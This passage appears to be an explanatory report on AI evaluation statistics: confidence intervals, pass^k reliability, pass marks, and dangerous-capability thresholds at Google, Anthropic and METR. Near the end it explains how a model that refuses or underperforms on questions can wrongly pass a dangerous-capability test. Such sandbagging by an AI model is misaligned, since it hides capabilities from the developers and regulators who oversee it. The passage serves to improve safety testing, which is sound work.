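| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the papers, all the items came from datasets that happened to be readily available, and another 27.0% relied partly on such datasets.

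The review covers papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out the newest agent benchmarks. Some of its categories involve judgment, and when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The low figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable than the count of disputed definitions, because it is easier to see whether a paper contains a test than whether a definition is widely accepted.

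Convenient items can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a math exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. The bookkeeping developer would have a similar problem if it took its 200 problems from a textbook, where accounts are tidy and no receipts are missing. It could check by giving the model a month of real accounts and comparing the results with a bookkeeper's. If the model solves 92% of the benchmark but makes errors in a third of the real accounts, the developer needs different problems or a narrower claim, because rescoring the benchmark won't help.

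### Rebuilt benchmarks

Researchers have tested whether scores hold up by building new versions of old benchmarks. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes the best-known case, in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two long-used collections of labeled pictures. Accuracy on the new ImageNet set was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the models ranked in almost the same order as before.

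Hardt argues from results like this that a model that does better on one dataset usually does better on others too, although its scores do not carry over, even between similar datasets. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test data away, but they put it online and competed on it for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase repeated in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Benchmarks still helped the field progress because model rankings usually held across datasets. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but used noisy pictures from the web. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

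Hardt thinks the case is weaker for language models. The image models were all trained on the same data, while language models are trained on different collections of internet text, and one may have been trained more for a particular test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Another difficulty is that many rankings now combine several tasks, and adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the best ones.

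A stable ranking would help a customer choose between two bookkeeping models, but it wouldn't show that either is good enough, because passing depends on the score itself. If the developer's 92% fell by 11 points on new problems, as the ImageNet scores did, the model would score 81% and fail, even if it still beat every rival. Koyejo adds that a company that distrusts a score can try the product on a small scale first, while a regulator often has to decide what evidence to require before anyone uses the product.

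### NIST's tests on blind data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program (AITE) tests models on data their developers have not seen. It has two kinds of participant, according to the road map NIST (2026) published on July 24. Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that others cannot access, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data and metrics. Participation is voluntary. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

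According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the program started with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the evaluation period began in August. NIST plans to expand the program in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. A public leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with measures of uncertainty.

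Blind data greatly reduces the risk of contamination, but it can make other faults harder to find. Outsiders exposed many of the errors in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its tasks and tests. If a sealed dataset has a wrong answer key, only NIST and the data provider can notice. They would need to have experts check the answers before the first model runs, and keep checking afterwards.

An association of accountants could in principle supply bookkeeping problems to the program, which would give customers a result that no developer could have trained for. The association might have to wait, because NIST will accept very few new tests in the first phase and will favor data providers whose tests are easy to add and likely to have a large impact.

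## Estimating a success rate from a pass count

Even if all 184 of the bookkeeping model's passes are genuine, 92% is only an estimate of its success rate on bookkeeping problems in general. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

If a model passes *x* of *n* independent items, the estimated rate is p̂ = *x*/*n*, and its standard error is

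SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*) = √(0.92 × 0.08/200) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval, called the normal interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Here it runs from 88.2% to 95.8%.

The normal interval uses the observed rate to calculate the standard error, but the amount of luck in a count depends on the true rate. The Wilson interval corrects this. For each possible true rate *p*, the method calculates the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and keeps *p* if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The rates that remain lie between the two values of

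[p̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 184 passes out of 200, the Wilson interval is 87.4% to 95.0%. It extends further below the observed 92% than above it because scores vary more at a true rate of 87% than at 95%, so lower rates are harder to rule out.

### Small benchmarks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard statistical methods from other sciences to language model tests and recommended the normal interval for benchmarks with many questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this interval when *n* is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the interval can perform badly on small benchmarks. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval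 contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The normal interval is less reliable when the success rate is near 100%. If a model passes every item, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. If a benchmark has 20 items and the model's true success rate is 95%, the model will pass all 20 in about 36% of runs, and the nominal 95% interval will contain the true rate in only about 64% of runs.

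| Method | 184 of 200 | 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.2–95.8% | 85.4–104.6% |
| Wilson | 87.4–95.0% | 76.4–99.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 87.4–95.0% | 76.2–98.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 87.3–95.4% | 75.1–99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates that assumption with the test results. Clopper–Pearson intervals cover the true rate at least 95% of the time but are usually wider than necessary. The choice of method matters little for the full bookkeeping benchmark, but it would matter if the developer published a separate score for the 20 problems that involve foreign currency.

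### Items that come in groups

All these methods treat the 200 problems as independent. Suppose instead that the benchmark asks five questions about each of 40 clients' accounts. A model that misreads one client's records may then miss all five questions. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results in a group are. It is 0 if two results from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups, and 1 if all the results in a group are the same. With groups of *g* items, the variance of the score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

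1 + (*g* − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

With a correlation of 0.3, the 200 problems provide only as much information as 200/2.2 ≈ 91 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.9 to 2.8 points, and the Wilson interval widens to 84.6–96.0%.

Some real benchmarks need a much larger correction. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which use the results to measure how alike the items in each group are. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger.

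*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether evaluators can predict this loss before they run a test. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of school math problems, each generated from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored one small model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The simple formula understated this increase by 13–21%, mostly because the templates came from a small pool. A version that accounted for the pool's size predicted the increase almost exactly.

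Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.03 between tasks from the same software project, but 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. One or two projects are too few to estimate how much projects differ, so intervals that Qiu made by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. When Qiu instead widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, using a correlation estimated from other models' results, it contained the true score about 95% of the time. The bookkeeping developer could estimate its correlation from an earlier build in the same way.

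### Variation between items and between trials

The score also varies from trial to trial. Let *p*ᵢ again be the chance that the model solves item *i* on a single trial. Let τ² be the variance of *p*ᵢ across the whole population of bookkeeping problems, and *w* the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which measures the randomness of single trials. If the developer draws *n* independent items and runs *m* trials on each, the variance of the average score is

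τ²/*n* + *w*/(*nm*).

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives this formula for AI agents, and Miller's article has an equivalent one. Adding items reduces both terms, but adding trials reduces only the second. Even if the developer knew the exact *p*ᵢ for all 200 problems, it would not know how well the model does on problems left out of the benchmark.

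The table shows the standard error of generalized accuracy for three models that all score 92%. For the model in the middle column, half of the single-trial variance comes from differences between problems and half from the randomness of the answers.

| Items and trials | Same problems every time | Half and half | Same chance on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 trial each | 1.9 points | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
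| 200 items, 5 trials each | 1.9 points | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 200 items, unlimited trials | 1.9 points | 1.4 points | 0 |
| 400 items, 1 trial each | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

For the model in the middle column, 200 new problems improve the estimate as much as unlimited trials on the old ones. The developer can tell which column its model belongs in only by running at least two trials per item.

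A common mistake is to count every trial as a new problem. If the developer ran five trials on each of 200 problems and got 920 passes out of 1,000, the Wilson formula would give 90.2–93.5%, which appears to clear the 90% pass mark. But if the model always solves the same 184 problems, the correct interval for generalized accuracy is still 87.4–95.0%. The developer should average the five results for each problem and treat the data as 200 scores.

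The only uncertainty in estimating benchmark accuracy comes from the randomness of the trials, so a developer can make the estimate as precise as they like by repeating them. But Milletarì and Kundu point out that more trials can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

Lowering the temperature makes repeated trials agree more often, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being correct on each is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. This removes the variance between trials but triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. Miller therefore advises evaluators to do so only if they want to know how the model performs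 at the lower setting.

### NIST's statistical models

NIST's AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applies a method that is well established in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). A simple GLMM for test results is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the item,

where *p* is the chance of a pass. The analyst estimates an ability for each AI model and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of items. Averaging the predicted chance of a pass over that whole population gives the generalized accuracy.

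Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a science test; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. The GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the ordinary averages but had narrower confidence intervals.

According to NIST, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In these pairs, one model was better on the benchmark's questions, but the data didn't show that it would be better on similar ones. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were too wide, because it includes uncertainty about the choice of questions.

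A GLMM can also show where the variation comes from. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about tables and the other on whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table problems varied less when a model repeated the same question but more from one question to another. An evaluator seeking a better estimate for the table task would therefore have more reason to write new questions than to repeat old ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models.

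The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across problems. NIST reports the gain for statistical models that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions fit the data, and notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions. The method would add little to the bookkeeping developer's original test, because with one AI model and one trial per problem, the developer can't separate differences in difficulty from randomness in the answers.

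### Comparing two models on the same items

Build 3.2.0 of the bookkeeping model solved 190 problems, and build 3.1.0 solved 184. We can't rule out luck from the totals alone, because the difference of three percentage points has a standard error of 2.5 points. But both builds tried the same problems, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores.

Miller recommends using this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error of the differences. A problem that both builds solved, or both failed, adds a difference of zero. If only the new build solved *b* problems and only the old one solved *c*, the standard error is

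√{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*}.

The same totals, 184 and 190, could come from very different item-level results.

| Solved only by the new build | Solved only by the old build | Standard error of the difference | Chance of so uneven a split if the builds are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.2 points | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 points | 11% |
| 16 | 10 | 2.5 points | 33% |

In the first case the developer has fairly good evidence of an improvement, and in the last it has almost none. An outsider who sees only the two totals can't tell which case applies, which is a good reason to publish per-item results. Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal interval was also unreliable for paired differences on small benchmarks, and they recommend a Bayesian version.

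Evaluators can also use paired differences to decide how many items a benchmark needs. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 7.85 × *v*/δ² items, where *v* is the variance of the differences. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 items. That figure mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9; the example's starting figures give 1/12, which reduces the answer to about 727. Both numbers apply only if the evaluator has removed the randomness between trials. With one trial per item, the evaluator would need about 3,600 items.

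Two builds of the same product usually disagree less than the models in Miller's example. If the bookkeeping builds disagreed on 5% of problems, the developer would need about 430 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

### Success at least once and success every time

Two models with the same average score can differ in how often they succeed when they repeat a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For an item that the model solves with probability *p* on each independent trial,

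pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

At a success rate of 80% and *k* = 5, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 32.8%. Evaluators should calculate both measures for each item, then average each one across items. If a model scores 80% because it always solves the same four-fifths of the items, both averages equal 80%. The gap between them therefore shows how much the model's success varies from trial to trial.

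Pass^k describes *k* attempts at the same item. If a bookkeeper gives a model with 92% generalized accuracy five different problems chosen at random, the model has a 66% chance of solving them all, whether or not it is consistent across attempts at the same problem.

If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* trials on an item, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents that deal with users, gives the formula as C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different groups of *k* trials that can be chosen from *n*. With 8 successes in 10 trials and *k* = 5, the estimate is 56/252, or 22.2%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power instead gives 32.8%. That method overestimates on average because lucky runs raise the result more than unlucky ones lower it.

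The choice of estimate changes the result in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on 507 business tasks with 20 trials each. GPT-5.2 succeeded on every trial for 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but the paper used the simpler estimate and reported a pass^20 of 11.75%.

Most of the reported gaps were large even with the more generous estimate. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials, the highest of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success, at 58.31%, but second by pass^20, at 46.89%. The gaps can be large even with few trials. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell two- to threefold between pass@3 and pass^3.

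### Princeton's study of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the study that the Princeton group drew on for its comment to NIST. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two agent benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web research, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. The study used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

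The study uses twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures compare | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions and costs when an agent repeats a task | Agents often failed to repeat a success. They chose similar actions each time but in a different order. |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Rewording still caused more trouble than tool failures or format changes. |
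| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Average confidence became more accurate. On GAIA, agents barely improved at predicting which tasks they would fail. |
| Safety | Actions and the rules for the task, including the harm from violations | The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. With five runs, an agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result, and the researchers corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake. With few runs, the new version still makes agents look somewhat more consistent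 than they are. A task with an even chance of success should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeded on 16.7% of tasks, scored 0.80, largely because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. An agent with 50.3% accuracy had the lowest score, 0.55. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, and a buyer who wants repeated success should look at pass^k.

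Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases while accuracy rose steadily. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved slowly partly because robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent and had little room to rise. The consistency scores are stronger evidence of slow improvement, since they were well below the maximum and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a rare but severe failure.

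The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and each τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

At a 92% success rate, the pattern of failures matters. If the bookkeeping developer ran every problem five times and the same 16 failed each time, it could look for what they have in common and warn customers to check that kind of work. If different problems failed in each run, customers would have to check everything. One objection is that reliability will improve without separate attention as models become more capable, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but note that current agents are far from it.

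## Setting the pass mark, for one benchmark and for many

Whether 92% is good enough depends on what customers do with the answers, and the bookkeeping developer never explained why it required 90%. A pass mark needs a reason that doesn't depend on the model's own score. Developers can base it on how serious the errors would be, on how well people or earlier models do on the same test, or on an analysis of the harm a model could cause.

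### Where a pass mark comes from

Suppose each right answer saves a customer $5 of a bookkeeper's time, and each wrong one costs $45 to find and fix. If the model's success rate is *p*, the customer gains 5*p* − 45(1 − *p*) dollars per problem on average, which is zero when *p* is 90%. In general, if a right answer saves *B* and a wrong one costs *C*, the customer breaks even at

*p* = *C*/(*B* + *C*).

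A mark of 90% therefore suits customers for whom an error costs nine times what a right answer saves. They break even at 90% and gain only $1 per problem at 92%. If wrong figures go straight into tax returns and cost $495 each, the break-even rate is 99%. If a bookkeeper checks every figure, a right answer might save only $3 and a wrong one cost $7, so the model would be worth using above 70%. A developer with both kinds of customer should say which kind its mark is for.

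When nobody can quantify the harm from errors, a developer can compare the model with people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, does this for several biology tests. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. On an RNA sequence design task, a model has to beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, and the best participant's score serves as a higher mark.

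A human baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe how they recruited the participants and how the human test differed from the model's, because some reports describe a score as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. A human baseline can also be low, as the experts' 22.1% was. If professional bookkeepers scored that low on the 200 problems, a model that matched them would still give customers mostly wrong figures.

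An earlier model is a cheaper baseline. The bookkeeping developer could require a new build to do at least as well as one that has already served customers satisfactorily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applies the same idea to dangerous abilities in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under this framework, a developer can use a lighter assessment if its new model scores no higher than a reference model whose risks were acceptable and nothing else about the new model adds to the risk. The comparison is reliable only if there is good evidence that the older model was safe.

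A risk model starts from the harm. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. It divided each attack into seven phases, then asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Google used the answers to interpret its model's test results. The difficult step is turning such an analysis into a score, and METR warns in its draft that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm. Two careful teams could start with the same analysis and choose different marks, so it is important that they publish their reasons. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to justify their criteria for accepting risk, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

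The model's latest score is a poor basis for a release pass mark. If the bookkeeping model was already scoring about 92% in development, the developer could choose 90% because it sounds demanding and the model will probably pass. That mark would reflect what the model can do rather than what customers need, though it would still be useful in a regression test. To check a release mark, the developer can ask whether the reason for requiring 90% would still hold if the model had scored 85%.

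### Two decision rules for the same 200 problems

The developer must also decide how strong the evidence should be that the model meets the mark. It could accept any model that scores at least 90%, which takes 180 correct answers. Or it could require the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval to reach 90%. That takes 189 correct answers, because 188 give a lower end of 89.8%.

If a model has a true success rate of *p* and the problems are independent, its chance of getting at least *m* of 200 right is

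P(accept) = Σ C(200, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to 200,

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* problems from 200. The table gives the exact results for both rules.

| True success rate | Accepted with 180 or more | Accepted with 189 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 88% | 22.7% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 1.7% |
| 92% | 87.8% | 11.7% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 70.0% |
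| 97% | Over 99.9% | 98.2% |

With a pass mark of 180, a model that solves only 88% of problems has a 22.7% chance of being wrongly accepted. With a mark of 189, that model almost never passes, but a model that solves 92% has an 88.3% chance of being wrongly rejected. The bookkeeping model, with 184 correct answers, passes at 180 but fails at 189.

An operating characteristic (OC) curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true rate. It comes from acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects a sample of a shipment and decides whether to take the rest. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines a sampling plan by the sample size and the largest number of defective items the buyer will tolerate. For the bookkeeping test, the sample is 200 problems and the limit is 20 wrong answers under one rule or 11 under the other. Lowering the limit reduces the chance of acceptance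 for models of every quality. Testing more problems makes the curve steeper, so the test separates good models from bad ones more sharply.

*Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), written for US military testers, explains why a single required rate forces one side to take most of the risk. If the required rate is 90%, a model just below it is almost as likely to be accepted as one just above it. With a pass mark of 180, either model has about a 56% chance of acceptance, so the customer often gets a model that falls slightly short. With a pass mark of 189, the chance is about 2%, so a developer whose model barely meets the requirement almost always fails.

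In one of Truett's examples, a system must succeed 90% of the time, and the testers allow two failures in 50 trials. A system that succeeds 95% of the time would have only a 54% chance of passing. If the testers allow only one failure, the chance drops to 28%.

Truett's remedy is to choose two rates, one that should nearly always pass and one that should nearly always fail. The testers then set a limit on the risk of each error and look for a sample size and pass mark that meet both limits. Suppose the bookkeeping developer wants to accept a model that solves 95% of problems and reject one that solves 90%. A pass mark of 186 out of 200 would wrongly reject the better model 7.8% of the time and wrongly accept the worse one 9.3% of the time. The current model, with 184, would fail.

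The closer the two rates are, the more problems the test needs. Truett's plan for separating 90% from 80%, with at most a 10% risk of error on each side, takes 86 trials. Separating 90% from 85% takes 288. If the bookkeeping developer wanted to accept models at 92% and reject those at 88%, it would need about 370 problems. These figures assume independent problems that represent the customers' work, so a benchmark with several questions about each client would need more problems.

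The interval rule makes the developer prove that its model is good enough, which is reasonable if customers will rely on the figures without checking them. If a bookkeeper checks everything, a few wrong acceptances may do less harm than keeping useful models off the market. Either way, the developer should publish the curve with the rule, since customers can't work out from "at least 90%" alone how often a model at 88% would pass.

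### Passing 18 benchmarks out of 20

A developer that declares several benchmarks needs a pass mark for each one and a rule for combining the results. The strictest rule requires the model to pass them all, which can reject a good model by chance. If a good model has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. To raise that to 95%, the developer would have to reduce the risk on each test to about 0.5%, by using more items or lowering the pass marks.

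Allowing a few failures makes a sound model more likely to pass, but it also lets models with real weaknesses pass. The table compares a model that is sound on all 20 benchmarks with one that is sound on 18 and certain to fail the other two.

| Passes required | Sound model accepted | Model with two certain failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 36% | Never |
| At least 19 | 74% | Never |
| At least 18 | 92% | 40% |
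| At least 17 | 98% | 77% |

The pass count doesn't show which benchmarks a model failed, or by how much. One model might pass 18 of 20 and score 89% on the other two, which test how neatly it formats reports. Another might also pass 18 but score 50% on payroll and tax. A customer who runs payroll could use the first model but not the second.

Averaging the scores has a similar problem, because strong results offset weak ones. A model that scores 95% on 18 benchmarks and 50% on the other two, payroll and tax, averages 90.5%, which would meet an average mark of 90%. Averaging makes sense if the benchmarks cover interchangeable tasks and the customer only cares about the total number of errors, but it makes less sense if the customer needs each task to work. The developer could combine the two approaches by requiring a pass on both payroll and tax and averaging the rest.

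Overlapping benchmarks make a pass count harder to interpret. If ten tests measured the same skill so closely that their results always agreed, a sound model would pass all ten 95% of the time, instead of the 60% expected if the results were independent, but the ten passes would be no better evidence than one. Overlap also gives some skills extra weight. If 12 of the 20 benchmarks mostly test arithmetic, a model that calculates well could pass most of the 20 even if it does poorly on tax law. A developer could also raise its pass count by adding tests of what its model already does well.

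A combined count can hide large differences between test sets. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests and none of 13 in a newer one. The combined score is 11 of 25, or 44%, which a model with middling results on both sets could also get.

### When a low score is the pass

In a test for a dangerous ability, the model passes if it scores below the mark. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, requires a model to score below the mark on every listed benchmark. A model that reaches even one mark is subject to more thorough tests and stricter rules. The template leaves the marks blank but advises setting them well below the scores of human experts and reference models. On BioLP-bench, for example, a test of laboratory protocols, the average expert scores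 38.4%.

Adding a benchmark to this template makes it less likely to miss a dangerous model and more likely to flag a harmless one. Adding a criterion has the opposite effect if a model must meet every criterion before it causes concern. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model designs DNA fragments meant to evade the screening used by gene synthesis companies. It reaches the "low concern" level only if it meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method, so a model that succeeded for only nine pathogens would not reach it. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically.

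Weak elicitation causes models to be wrongly accepted in tests like these. Suppose a chemistry test has 200 questions, and models pass by scoring below 50%. A model that can answer 60% of the questions has a 0.2% chance of passing if it tries them all. But if it refuses a quarter of the questions regardless of whether it knows the answers, its expected score falls to 45%, and its chance of passing rises to about 91%. A longer test makes this worse. With 2,000 questions, the model would almost certainly pass, because the extra questions measure its score more precisely without making it refuse less often.

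Developers therefore remove refusals before testing what a model knows. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks. Under METR's stricter template for models near its danger thresholds, testers must show that a model can't do a task even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access might make, including further training on harmful tasks.

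Since testers can never be sure they have found the best prompt or tool, they also need a safety margin below the mark. METR's draft framework lists what the margin should cover, including poor elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that users may get around. It suggests basing part of the margin on past experience. If better tools had raised the scores of earlier models by 15 points in the year after release, the chemistry developer could subtract 15 points from its mark.

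| Rule for ruling out an ability of 50% or more | Highest passing score out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Observed score below 50% | 99 |
| Upper end of the 95% Wilson interval below 50% | 86 |
| Upper end below 35%, which leaves a 15-point margin | 56 |

The interval accounts only for chance, so it cannot replace the margin for weak elicitation. Because the harmful mistake here is to underestimate the model, the cautious rule uses the upper end of the interval, not the lower end as in the bookkeeping test.

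### Google's alert thresholds

Google sets two levels for each main danger. The "critical capability level" is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A lower alert threshold should warn the company that a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the gap between the two levels a safety buffer. It also notes that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out an ability than Google does, so the tests need to be conservative.

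Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level and continued to apply safeguards. The company allows a further margin for the limits of its tests and risk models. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached the critical level, it labels the model accordingly and responds with safeguards. Google must therefore show that a model is below the level, much as the bookkeeping developer must show under the interval rule that its model is above 90%. Outsiders could check the margin only if Google stated it as a number.

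Google can move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is still acceptable and the model's abilities remain far from the critical level. Google has a fair reason to do this, since an alert that every new model triggers is soon useless. But the model's own result prompts the change, which makes it similar to setting the bookkeeping mark just below the current score. Readers should look for evidence that the critical level is still distant, preferably from tests other than the one that triggered the alert.

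A change in the framework can also change a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under a revised framework, which the company considered better calibrated to real-world harm. Google still kept its safeguards in place. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and showed no significant change on the virology test, so the revision probably explains much of the different verdict.

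### Anthropic's biology marks

Anthropic's September card uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The card gives marks for five automated tests.

| Test | Threshold it informs | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
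| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | CB-1 | All 10 pathogens | 1 pathogen |
| RNA prediction and design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants | Above the mark |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of a specialized protein model | Above the mark |

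Mythos 5.1 reached the mark on four of the five, but Anthropic didn't base its decisions on that count. It treated the model as having CB-1 abilities, as it had with earlier models, because it couldn't confidently rule them out. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, despite exceeding both relevant marks, mainly because experts who worked with the model found that it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made technical errors.

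This is consistent with Anthropic's description of the CB-2 tests as measuring abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for the danger. A model that fails such a test probably can't replace an expert, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Once a model exceeds the marks, the tests no longer rule anything out, and the decision depends on the experts' judgment. In June, Anthropic had already called the same decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR said that AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to argue that their models are safe, an argument that gets weaker as scores rise.

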